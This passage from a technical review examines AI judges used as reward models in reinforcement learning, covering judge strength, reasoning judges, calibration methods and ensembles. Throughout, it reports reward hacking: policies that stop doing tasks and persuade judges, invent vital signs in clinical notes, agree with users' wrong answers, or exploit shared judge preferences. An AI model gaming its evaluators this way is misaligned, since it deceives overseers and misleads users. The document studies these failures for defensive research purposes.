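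The design also doesn't test a judge clearly weaker than its policy, the case in which the gap explanation is most plausible. Only one judge, Qwen3-0.6B, was smaller than its policy, a 1.5B model, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did (58.5% against 61%). Its results showed no effect of the gap, but it came from a different model family, and the judge it was compared with had already been fooled almost completely.

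The two explanations may differ less than they seem to when choosing a judge. Wang tested four judges on both policies, and all four had a lower AUC on the stronger policy's answers. The 1.5B judge's AUC fell from 0.74 to 0.68, and the 7B judge's from 0.89 to 0.87. The stronger policy's mistakes were harder to spot, so even if only the judge's quality matters, that quality depends on which policy's answers it judges.

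### Judges that reason before scoring

Letting a judge reason before it answers is another way to make it stronger, but it uses more tokens. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges with and without reasoning on general instructions. They trained Qwen3 models to reproduce the scores, from 0 to 9, of a reference judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Some of these smaller judges gave only a score. Others learned to copy the reference judge's written reasoning before training further with reinforcement learning. A third group learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then used each judge to train policies of 4B to 8B parameters for up to 1,200 steps.

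The agreement figures below use a scale on which 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. The last column summarizes how the reference judge scored the policies.

| Judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference score of the policies by the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell after a peak |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell after a peak |
| 4B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 85.1 | Stayed low |
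| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Stayed low |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Agreement on a fixed test set did not predict these outcomes. The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement and still failed, while a 4B judge with lower agreement appeared to succeed. Among judges without reasoning, a larger one raised the peak and delayed the decline but didn't prevent it.

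The apparent success was reward hacking. Liu and colleagues read the outputs of a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the stronger judge, a 4B reasoning model, and found that the policy had stopped doing the tasks. In all of the more than 100 examples they inspected, it used a systematic strategy to persuade a judge that its answers were good. The strategy also fooled the much larger reference judge, even after the researchers rewrote that judge's instructions to counter it. It fooled GPT-4.1 as well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, where the policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, close to the 92.4% scored by OpenAI's o3.

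Raychev and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. At every size, their reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories than judges that answered directly, but the direct judges trained better policies in seven of eight matched settings. The reference model's rating of one policy trained with a 4B reasoning judge peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. By then, a policy trained using the original model as the judge, without any judge training, had reached 542.

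The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges with reinforcement learning alone, and judges trained that way also failed in Liu and colleagues' study. In both studies, the best judges had learned by imitating the reference judge in its own format, which was direct answers in one study and long reasoning in the other. The rankings may therefore partly measure how closely each judge copied the reference judge, including its blind spots. Neither study shows that people would prefer the resulting policies.

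Reasoning also takes a lot of compute. The 8B judge trained to copy the most detailed reasoning wrote an average of 982 tokens per verdict, compared with 43 for a version trained on brief reasoning. Liu and colleagues used four machines with eight GPUs each to train a policy and another four to run the reasoning judge.

### Getting more from a cheaper judge

Changing how the policy trains can sometimes do the work of a better judge. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the idea that hacking often means climbing a narrow peak in the reward, where a slight change in the policy would lose most of the gain. If $\bar r(\theta)$ is the average reward of a policy with weights $\theta$, they maximise

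$$\bar r(\theta) - \gamma\,\lVert\nabla\bar r(\theta)\rVert^2,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty on steep gradients. To apply it, they calculate the gradient, move the weights slightly along it, and calculate the gradient again using the same answers. The difference between the two gradients shows which direction is getting steeper, and they subtract a multiple of it from the update. This adds little time because the policy samples no new answers. In one of their mathematics runs, generating the answers took 7.4 seconds per step, and the penalty lengthened the update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds.

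They tested the method on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the judge. Unlike Wang's judges, this one saw the correct answer.

| Reward and regularisation | Accuracy of 0.5B policy | Accuracy of 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Judge, no regularisation | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge, penalty for drifting from the reference copy | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Judge, gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% |
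| Automatic check of the answer, no regularisation | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| Automatic check of the answer, gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% |

A 0.5B policy trained with a weaker judge and gradient regularisation reached the same accuracy as one trained with a stronger judge and no regularisation. The stronger judge might also have done better with regularisation, but the result is a reason to try regularisation before paying for a larger judge. The 0.5B figures are averages of three runs, and the 1.5B figures come from single runs.

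The method may not help with every kind of error. Ackermann and colleagues point out that it could steer the policy towards a broad region where the reward is wrong. Wang's weaker judges accepted nearly half of all wrong answers before training began, so their errors look more like a broad region than a narrow peak. The gains above may not carry over to judges without reference answers.

The same small model may also give better verdicts if they are read from its internal activations. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran each answer and criterion through a frozen Qwen3-1.7B and trained a linear classifier to predict GPT-4o's verdict from the model's activations. On science questions, the classifier's agreement with GPT-4o (macro-F1) was 0.835, compared with 0.443 when the same model wrote out its verdicts. A policy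 trained with the classifier reached a rubric score of 0.643, up from 0.232. A policy trained with an 8B judge that wrote its verdicts reached 0.594, and the judging took 10.7 times as long. However, the classifier had the advantage of being trained on GPT-4o's labels, unlike the 8B judge.

For problems with a short final answer, the judge can solve the problem itself before deciding. Zhou found that a judge told to recompute the answer still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first. A judge that accepts only answers matching its own accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can be no higher than its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7%. The result is partly due to Zhou's policy having to answer without reasoning. On problems that are hard for the judge too, the limit would be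 much higher.

### Choosing between judges

The first step is to consider alternatives to a judge. If the prompts have answer keys, those should be used instead. Otherwise, the baseline RLAIF has to beat is the policy fine-tuned on the strongest affordable model's answers to a few thousand prompts.

The next step is to measure each candidate judge on the current policy's answers. With about 200 labelled wrong answers, the standard error is 0.026 for a false-positive rate of 0.16 and 0.035 for a rate of 0.45. Some of the labels should be checked by hand. Of 50 answers from the 1.5B policy that the automatic check had marked wrong and Wang's 7B judge had accepted, 12 were right answers that the check had misread.

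Zhou suggests estimating the risk of hacking before training by multiplying the judge's false-positive rate by the share of the policy's answers that are wrong. For Wang's 0.5B policy, this gives 0.11 with the 7B Qwen judge and 0.30 with the 1.5B one. In the eight cells that Wang used to compare predictors, the product tracked the depth of hacking more closely than AUC did, with a rank correlation of 0.88 against 0.76. A better judge matters most when the policy is often wrong, because the judge's acceptance rate can exceed the policy's accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers. A policy that is right 90% of the time therefore leaves little to exploit unless its accuracy falls.

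The same error rates give a rough limit on what to pay. If the error rates stay fixed and GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, early progress per answer is proportional to $J$. Let $s$ be the cost of sampling and training on an answer and $c$ the cost of judging it. The judge to prefer is the one with the higher

$$\frac{J}{s+c}.$$

At the start, Wang's 7B and 1.5B Qwen judges had $J$ of about 0.64 and 0.35 on the 0.5B policy's answers. If $s$ is 1 and the smaller judge costs 0.2 per answer, the larger one is worth using if it costs less than about 1.18 per answer, or about six times as much as the smaller one. When sampling is expensive, a costly judge raises the total cost by a smaller proportion, so it is easier to justify.

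This calculation is only valid before the policy adapts, so each remaining candidate needs a pilot run with the regularisation planned for the full run. The pilot should end with a new measurement of $J$ on new answers and a measurement of the policy's true accuracy under greedy decoding. The later $J$ goes into the formula, and a judge is worth having only if its policy has improved by more than the noise. All of Wang's judges would have failed that test with the 0.5B policy, including the one with the best error rates, so paying for the larger judge would have protected the policy from damage without improving it.

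In each of Wang's cells, $h$ reached 0.3 within 50 steps on average, so even a short pilot would have caught the problem. A short pilot would have missed the problem that Liu and colleagues found, because their policies improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps before the reference judge's scores rose sharply, and they could only tell why by reading the answers. A judge that passes the pilot is therefore worth testing in a longer run, with people reading a sample of the answers it scores highest at regular intervals.

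## Calibrating the judge's confidence

Changes that make a judge more accurate can also make its confidence less reliable. This happened in 2022 when Bai and colleagues had their judge reason before choosing. Its choices improved, but its probabilities moved close to 0 or 1, and the preference model was trained on those probabilities.

### Soft, hard and clamped labels

A *soft label* is the judge's probability that an answer is the better one. A *hard label* is that probability rounded to 0 or 1. A *clamped label* is the probability limited to a fixed range, so a clamp of 0.40–0.60 turns 0.97 into 0.60 but leaves 0.55 unchanged.

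When the judge answered without reasoning, soft labels gave much better results than hard ones. Bai and colleagues suspected this was because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated. When the judge reasoned first, clamping its probabilities to 20–80% improved results slightly, and clamping them to 40–60% helped further, so the team used that range for its main results. Without a clamp, the policies learned to give more extreme answers. The team based these findings on its impressions of the answers rather than on measurements.

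The clamp had this effect because, under the preference-model loss, a label of $p$ pulls the score gap between two answers towards $\ln(p/(1-p))$. If training penalises drift from the starting policy $\pi$, its ideal end point is a policy proportional to $\pi(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$, where $r(y)$ is the score of answer $y$ and $\beta$ is larger when the penalty is weaker. The gap therefore multiplies the odds of the preferred answer over the other by $(p/(1-p))^\beta$.

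Suppose a policy declines a request harshly 1% of the time and gently otherwise, and the judge prefers the harsh version. With $\beta = 4$, training to the end point would give:

| Label for the harsh answer | Score gap | Odds multiplied by | Share of harsh answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 5 | 5% |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 256 | 72% |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 96 million | over 99.99% |

A preference model rarely sees the same pair twice, so it learns roughly the average label over similar pairs. If the judge prefers one style in 90% of such pairs, hard labels average 0.90 and lead to a gap of 2.20. Clamping the labels to 20–80% lowers the average to 0.74 and the gap to 1.05, and clamping them to 40–60% lowers the average to 0.58 and the gap to 0.32.

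The clamp may also have helped by giving helpfulness more weight in the total score. It shrank the harmlessness gaps in a preference model that also learned helpfulness from human labels.

### What a more accurate judge would justify

Bai and colleagues tuned the clamp to one 2022 judge, so there is no reason to copy their numbers for other judges. If reasoning always drives the judge's probabilities to 0 or 1, they show only which response it chose, and the calibrated label for that choice is the judge's accuracy. The label should be 0.60 for a judge that is right 60% of the time and 0.90, a log-odds gap of 2.20, for one that is right 90% of the time. Clamping the better judge's labels to 0.60 would shrink its gaps to less than a fifth of that size.

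Widening the clamp to match the average accuracy is still crude. A judge that is right on 98% of clear pairs and 65% of close ones, with equal numbers of each, has an average accuracy of 81.5%, which gives every pair a gap of 1.48. The gap should be 3.89 for the clear pairs and only 0.62 for the close ones.

Sampling the judge's reasoning several times and averaging recovers some of this difference, because the samples disagree more often on close pairs. Five samples are not enough to give a calibrated probability by themselves. If 90% of the judge's possible lines of reasoning favour one answer, all five samples will agree 59% of the time, and the average will then be close to 1. The samples can also all share the same mistake.

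Later judges also spread their probability over a narrower range of scores when they write out their reasoning first. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured this spread as a standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 1. It fell from 0.103 to 0.039 for GPT-4o and from 0.101 to 0.060 for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's accuracy on RewardBench, using the average score, also fell, from 79.3% to 72.7%.

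Dropping the reasoning can make a judge less accurate or more easily biased, though. When Prometheus-2-7B, a small model trained as a judge, had to pick the better of two answers, its accuracy on another benchmark was 75.4% with reasoning and 33.4% without. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that reasoning made Qwen3-4B less sensitive to every bias tested, including bias from a planted claim that 90% of people preferred one of the answers. A team that needs the reasoning can keep it and correct the probabilities afterwards.

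### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of calibration is *expected calibration error* (ECE). It groups answers into bins by the probability the judge gives that each is right, takes the absolute difference between the average probability and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages those differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the judge's probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower values are better for both measures.

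Suppose a judge scores ten answers. It gives six of them 0.9, and four of those six are right. It gives the other four 0.2, and one of those is right. The ECE is

$$0.6\times|0.9-0.667| + 0.4\times|0.2-0.25| = 0.16.$$

For the Brier score, the four right answers at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each and the two wrong ones 0.81 each. The one right answer at 0.2 contributes 0.64 and the three wrong ones 0.04 each. The total is 2.42 over ten answers, so the Brier score is 0.242. Recalibration would replace 0.9 with 0.667 and 0.2 with 0.25.

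| Probabilities | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's own | 0.16 | 0.242 |
| Recalibrated | 0 | 0.208 |
| 0.5 for every answer | 0 | 0.250 |

The last row shows why ECE is not enough. Half the answers are right, so a judge that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but useless for training. The Brier score penalises such a judge for failing to tell right answers from wrong ones.

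ECE also needs a lot of labels. With 100 answers spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated judge would show an ECE of about 0.10 by chance.

### Fitting a curve

The confidence of today's judges usually needs correcting. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes pretrained models as reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and instruction tuning and RLHF as making calibration worse even when accuracy improves. This fits the experience of Bai and colleagues, whose well-calibrated judge was a pretrained model.

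To correct a judge, a team samples answers from the current policy, labels them using a source it trusts more than the judge, and collects the judge's probabilities under the instructions it will use in training. For a judge that reasons, these should be averages over several samples. The team then fits a curve on some of the prompts and measures ECE and the Brier score on the rest. *Platt scaling* uses the curve

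$$r = \sigma\!\left(a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right),$$

with $a$ and $b$ chosen to fit the labels. *Temperature scaling* sets $b = 0$ and $a = 1/T$, so a temperature $T$ above 1 pulls every probability towards 0.5. *Isotonic regression* fits any set of rising steps, which makes it more flexible but easier to overfit.

General-purpose models can need a large correction. When *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested them as content moderators, the best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and adjusting this single number cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. A temperature of 2.7 lowers a stated 99% to 85%, while 9.0 lowers it to 62%, close to the limit Bai and colleagues found by trial and error.

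Simple calibration curves are often enough. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), one temperature shared across several benchmarks reduced expected calibration error from 0.235–0.402 to 0.032–0.062. Separate temperatures and isotonic regression helped on some benchmarks and hurt on another.

Teams can also ask the judge to state a probability in words. When Landesberg tried this with GPT-5, the calibration error was 0.12, compared with 0.27 for the probabilities of its output tokens. But for all six models in *Safety-Flag*, token probabilities were better than stated ones at identifying likely mistakes. That is a reason to prefer token probabilities, since a rising calibration curve can correct the size of the probabilities but not their order. However, according to *VERDI* (2026), token probabilities after reasoning can stay near 1 even when the written reasoning contradicts the verdict.

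### What GRPO keeps of the correction

*ViRA* (2026) proves that GRPO cancels any shift or positive rescaling of a group's rewards, so calibrating a judge may not change the policy. If the judge gives only two different scores, recalibration has no effect on the policy as long as it keeps the higher score higher, because any such change is a shift and a positive rescaling.

When a group has three or more scores, a non-linear calibration curve can change their relative spacing, and *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that this change survives the normalisation. Suppose the judge scores three answers 0.99, 0.90 and 0.50. Their advantages are +0.91, +0.49 and −1.39. A temperature of 2.7 changes the scores to 0.85, 0.69 and 0.50, and the advantages to +1.17, +0.09 and −1.27. The order is the same, but the policy learns to prefer the first answer to the second much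 more strongly.

The effect disappears if the reward is the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, because Platt scaling is a linear function of the log-odds. A preference model has the same problem. In the ideal case, temperature-scaled labels would shrink all its score gaps by the same factor, and GRPO would undo the change. Clamping shrinks large gaps more than small ones, so some of its effect would remain.

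For a judge that gives ratings, a lookup table can replace a calibration curve. *SCRIBE* (2026), which trained models to use tools, had a judge score each subgoal from 0 to 3, then adjusted each score according to how often the whole task succeeded after it. If tasks with a 2 succeeded about as often as tasks with a 3, *SCRIBE* raised the 2. This changes the spacing between scores, so GRPO would not cancel it.

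Scale also matters when a reward combines several scores. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that rescaling one score can change which answers GRPO favours, so any calibration has to come before the scores are added.

Without division by the standard deviation, adding the same constant to every score in a group still has no effect, but the scale of the scores affects the update, so calibration can change how much each prompt matters. If the judge scores two answers 0.52 and 0.48, the update is small, while scores of 0.95 and 0.05 produce a large one.

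Another approach calibrates the advantages themselves. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SetGRPO*, had the same judge score fixed groups of answers twice and found that the two sets of scores could push the policy in opposite directions. Their method uses repeated scoring to estimate a range of plausible advantages for each group and trains only on groups whose update is unlikely to reverse. This protects against an inconsistent judge, but not one that makes the same mistake each time.

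### Calibrated Decision Rewards

Agnihotri and Kapoor ran the most direct test of a calibrated reward, training Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics using GRPO without the division. Their judge was a 27B Qwen model with an added output layer, trained to return probabilities for a list of named options. They asked the judge whether each final answer was correct, once with the two options in each order, and averaged the probabilities. They then applied Platt scaling with $a = 1.036$ and $b = -0.556$, which turns 0.90 into 0.85 and 0.50 into 0.36. They fitted these parameters on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models and kept them fixed during training.

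The baseline was an ordinary judge built on the same Qwen model. It used the same prompt, averaging and calibration labels, but took its probabilities from the model's next-token probabilities for the option letters. Its fitted curve made a larger correction, lowering 0.90 to 0.69.

Agnihotri and Kapoor compared both judges with the answer key on the 25,600 answers that the policy wrote in each run:

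| Measure | Decision model | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| AUC | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| Average reward minus true accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |
| Ranked the only right answer in a group first | 59.3% | 52.3% |
| Policy's MATH-500 score after training | 76.8% | 75.5% |

Halving the calibration error did not clearly improve the policy. The 1.3-point difference has a 95% interval from −0.5 to +3.1 and comes from one run with each judge. Both policies scored above the starting model's 72.2%.

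The gain was small partly because in 57% of groups the eight answers were all right or all wrong. The judges still gave these answers slightly different probabilities, but the policy could not learn from those differences to prefer right answers to wrong ones. A better judge could therefore help in only about 1,400 of the 3,200 groups. Even in those, the ordinary judge put right answers above wrong ones nearly as often as the better judge did.

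The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of calibration. The decision model was both better calibrated and better at ranking answers, and there was no run with its uncorrected probabilities, so a clear win could have come from either advantage. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's tests on fixed data, with 100 calibration labels each, the judges had almost the same ECE on other models' answers, 0.058 and 0.059, but Brier scores of 0.184 and 0.222. The decision model's advantage there was in telling right answers from wrong ones, an ability that Platt scaling cannot add.

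### Whether calibration lasts

In that run, the gap between the decision model's rewards and the policy's true accuracy stayed about the same for all 100 steps. The judge was less well calibrated in the separate run on hard problems, where it overestimated the policy's accuracy.

The share of right answers probably explains part of this, since it was 36% in the calibration data but only 17% on the hard problems. If nothing else changed, a drop of that size should lower the judge's log-odds by 1.01, so that a stated confidence of 0.50 becomes 0.27. A fixed calibration curve doesn't make this adjustment, so its estimates will tend to be too high on harder prompts and too low as the policy improves. The second error may be why both judges underestimated the policy on the full problem set.

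A curve fitted to one subject may also fail on another. The curve fitted to mathematics reduced the decision model's ECE in four other subjects but increased the ordinary judge's in all four, for example from 0.199 to 0.300 on instruction following. New labels can partly correct this. With 100 labelled coding answers, the decision model's ECE on code fell from 0.142 to 0.090.

Rare answers that the judge overrates are a more serious problem, because a sample from the current policy may not contain any. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The judge rewarded complete notes, including recorded vital signs, and overrated notes with invented vital signs. At the start of training, 1.6% of notes contained three or more invented vital signs, so a random sample of eight notes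 would include at least one such note about 12% of the time.

The researchers labelled eight notes, used them to rewrite the judge's rubric, and then trained the policy. When the eight notes came from the starting policy, the share of the trained policy's notes with three or more invented vital signs rose to 19.8%, and quality, as scored by a reference model, fell from 0.651 to 0.563. The researchers also tried *envelope sampling*, which trains a trial policy against the uncorrected judge and then samples from it, favouring its less likely answers. When the eight notes were chosen this way, the share fell to 1.0% and quality was 0.658. A language model, not a doctor, supplied the labels and the quality scores.

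A fitted curve would not have solved this even with the right notes, because it would give an honest note and an invented one the same new score if both had scored 0.9. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore had to change what the judge looked for.

They found the same weakness in a simpler test where the judge rewarded agreement with a user's wrong answer to a trivia question. The starting policy was wrong 3.1% of the time, but optimising it against the judge raised this to 37.7%. The error rate was still above 33% after 256 corrected labels on the starting policy's answers, but it was 2.1% with 256 labels from envelope sampling.

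A team should therefore fit the curve on the current policy's answers but also label some from a pilot run, especially those that the judge scores highly. It will have to repeat this as the policy changes. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes one schedule for this, in a system where a model predicts how well proposed training changes will work. The system pauses between stretches of reinforcement learning to test highly rated proposals, and adds the results to the records the model uses to make predictions. The records stay fixed within each stretch, so the reward doesn't change while the policy is learning from it.

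## Combining several judges

When a judge gives an honest answer and an invented one the same score, a calibration curve can't separate them, but a second judge with different weaknesses might. An *ensemble* is a group of judges whose scores are combined into one reward by a fixed rule. In this section, the members are different models, not one model given different principles. Ensembles cost more to run than a single judge, and they protect against a mistake only if some members don't make it.

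### Aggregation rules

Suppose three judges score four answers to one prompt from 0 to 1. Answer 1 is good, answer 2 is fair and answer 4 is poor. Answer 3 is wrong but persuasive, and judges A and B score it too highly. The last column gives the GRPO advantage of answer 3, which should be negative.

| Reward | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Standard deviation | Advantage of answer 3 |
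|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.27 | +1.10 |
| Judge B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.27 | +1.03 |
| Judge C | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.19 | −1.43 |
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.19 | +0.53 |
| Majority | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.43 | +0.58 |
| Minimum | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.23 | −0.99 |
| Mean minus disagreement | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.20 | −0.63 |
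| Learned weights | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.15 | −0.33 |

Taking the mean halves answer 3's advantage but still ranks it above answer 2. It also narrows the spread, because the judges' high and low scores for answer 3 partly cancel out.

Under the majority rule, each judge accepts any answer it scores at 0.5 or more, and an answer earns 1 if at least two judges accept it and 0 otherwise. This rule gives the widest spread of rewards, but it only separates answer 4 from the rest. Averaging the three verdicts would give the four answers 1, 1, 0.67 and 0, which also shows that one judge rejected answer 3.

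Taking the minimum ties answers 3 and 4 for the lowest score. It also lets any one judge, even a bad one, give an answer a low combined score. If judge C had scored all four answers 0.2, the minimum would be 0.2 for every answer in the group.

The next rule takes the mean of the judges' scores for each answer and subtracts their standard deviation. Answer 2 keeps its mean score because the judges agree on it, while answer 3 drops from 0.70 to 0.34. A multiplier on the standard deviation can adjust how heavily the rule penalizes disagreement.

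A learned aggregator learns from labelled answers how to combine the judges' scores. If the labels showed that judge C was the most reliable, a linear fit might give the judges weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, as in the last row. These weights produce the narrowest spread in the table, but GRPO compensates by dividing by the standard deviation.

When judges only accept or reject, the choice of rule trades false positives against false negatives. Suppose three judges each accept 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and make mistakes independently. A majority vote accepts 89.6% of right answers and 10.4% of wrong ones, which raises $J$ from 0.60 to 0.79. The minimum rule, which requires all three to accept, cuts false positives to 0.8% but accepts only 51.2% of right answers, so $J$ falls to 0.50. On a prompt where the policy is right 10% of the time, correctness explains 42% of the reward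 variance under the minimum rule, 38% under the majority and 17% with one judge. When the policy is right 90% of the time, the minimum rule's share drops to 9% and the other two are unchanged. Like other strict judges, the minimum rule suits hard prompts but becomes a poor choice as the policy masters them.

Taking the minimum also requires the models' scores to share a common zero. Ordinary preference-model training determines only the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so each model can add its own constant to all its scores for that prompt. If the models' scores are averaged, these constants cancel when GRPO subtracts the group average, but the minimum would come from the model with the lowest constant. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addressed this by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of each pair's scores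 towards zero.

### What shared errors cost

Three independent judges that are each right 80% of the time reach a correct majority with probability

$$0.8^3 + 3\times0.8^2\times0.2 = 0.896.$$

If judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time with three judges, 94.2% with five, and 98.0% with nine. Suppose instead that three such judges all give the same verdict for the same reason 60% of the time, and vote independently otherwise. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.6, and the majority is right $0.6\times0.8 + 0.4\times0.896 = 83.8\%$ of the time, a gain over one judge of 3.8 points rather than 9.6.

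The arithmetic for averaged scores is similar. If each of $n$ judges has error variance $\sigma^2$ and each pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the error variance of their mean is

$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

Averaging four judges whose errors have a pairwise correlation of $\rho = 0.6$ leaves 70% of the error variance of one judge. Averaging twenty leaves 62%, and adding more judges cannot reduce it below 60%. The effective number of judges is $\sigma^2$, the error variance of one judge, divided by the variance of the mean. This equals $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$, which is 1.43 for four judges.

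*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how correlated real judges are, using nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In MNLI and SNLI, the models decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the likelier explanation of a situation. The reference label for each item was the majority view of 100 people. A fourth test used ranked pairs of answers from RewardBench.

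| Task | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges about as informative as 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Choosing judges from different model families helped little, since the average correlation was 0.389 for pairs from different families and about 0.44 for pairs from the same family. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46.

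Even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, nine judges were worth only 2.7. Ambiguous items, where a judge can disagree with a narrow human majority without being clearly wrong, might therefore explain some of the shortfall, but not all of it. The comparison slightly favours the best judge, because Kohli identified it using the same labels. A team without labels might pick a worse one. Earlier work that supported panels had compared them with the average judge rather than the best.

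### What a learned aggregator can recover

Labels can help determine which judges to trust, but they can't supply information that all the judges lack. Kohli tried weighting judges by their measured accuracy, and also tried a standard method that estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes. On all four tasks, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the accuracy of a majority vote and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. Weights based on the correlations between judges closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI.

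Learned aggregation looks better when the judges assess different qualities. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) combined ten judges, with separate rubrics for qualities such as truthfulness, clarity and conciseness, to predict ratings of 2,000 answers. A language model gave these ratings while playing 14 personas, including a child, a professor and a chief executive. A small neural network explained 57.8% of the variance in the ratings, compared with 49.8% for the mean of the ten judges and 35.3% for the best single judge. An additive model, which shows how each judge's score affects the result, explained 57.5%.

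Much of that improvement would disappear in GRPO, where shifting or stretching the rewards doesn't change the advantages. Linear regression on the mean score only shifts and stretches it, yet explained 54.4%, so less than half of the network's gain over the mean could affect the policy. Sprejer and colleagues didn't train a policy. The additive model also gave the harmlessness judge very little weight, apparently because harmlessness did little to predict the personas' ratings. A policy trained on that model's scores could become more harmful and lose almost no reward, so a team may have to set a safety judge's weight by hand.

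### Whether ensembles prevent reward hacking

Eisenstein and colleagues conducted the fullest early study of ensembles in training. They pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, varying only the random seed within each size. They then fine-tuned each one into a preference model five times, using different seeds. The resulting preference models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data but gave different scores to the answers a policy produced after training against one of them.

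An ensemble can use that disagreement. When the researchers used the 3B models to select among summaries of Reddit posts, a single model's choices beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time on average. Selecting by the mean score of five models that differed only in fine-tuning raised this to 87.3%, and using five with different pretraining raised it to 90%. In reinforcement learning, ensembles with different pretraining also gave better results for the same amount of drift, and the policies trained with them showed the fewest falls in quality as the reward rose. The aggregation rule mattered less. The mean was usually at or near the top, and the minimum was generally worse.

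Reward hacking continued wherever all the ensemble members shared a preference. The helpful assistant learned to use lists in about half of its answers, although only 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for general quality, but became short and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. A penalty for disagreement can't prevent this because the members agree.

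These were small models that differed only in their random seeds, so a more varied ensemble might have done better. Rentschler and Roberts (2026) used such an ensemble in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* to train Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K. They asked four models whether each answer was correct. Three were frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, and the fourth was the policy itself, which changed during training. The reward was the average log probability that the four models assigned to "Yes".

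The reward rose more smoothly than when the policy was the only judge, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, as had happened with one judge. The policy had found formulaic patterns of reasoning that most of the judges scored highly. Averaging logarithms should have made such patterns harder to exploit than a plain mean would. If three judges give a wrong answer a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the plain mean is 0.68, but the average logarithm corresponds to a probability of only 0.29. A single judge can therefore lower the reward a great deal, but only if it detects the mistake.

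The choice of judges may have weakened this ensemble. The policy could influence one judge directly through its own training, and accuracy had also declined late in training when SmolLM was the only judge. Still, the experiment is good evidence that using different model families is not enough. A small amount of outside information worked better. When Rentschler and Roberts returned to using the policy as its only judge, but showed it the correct answer on 10% of the training prompts, accuracy remained stable. With 1%, it declined only slightly.

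### A limit on what the policy can exploit

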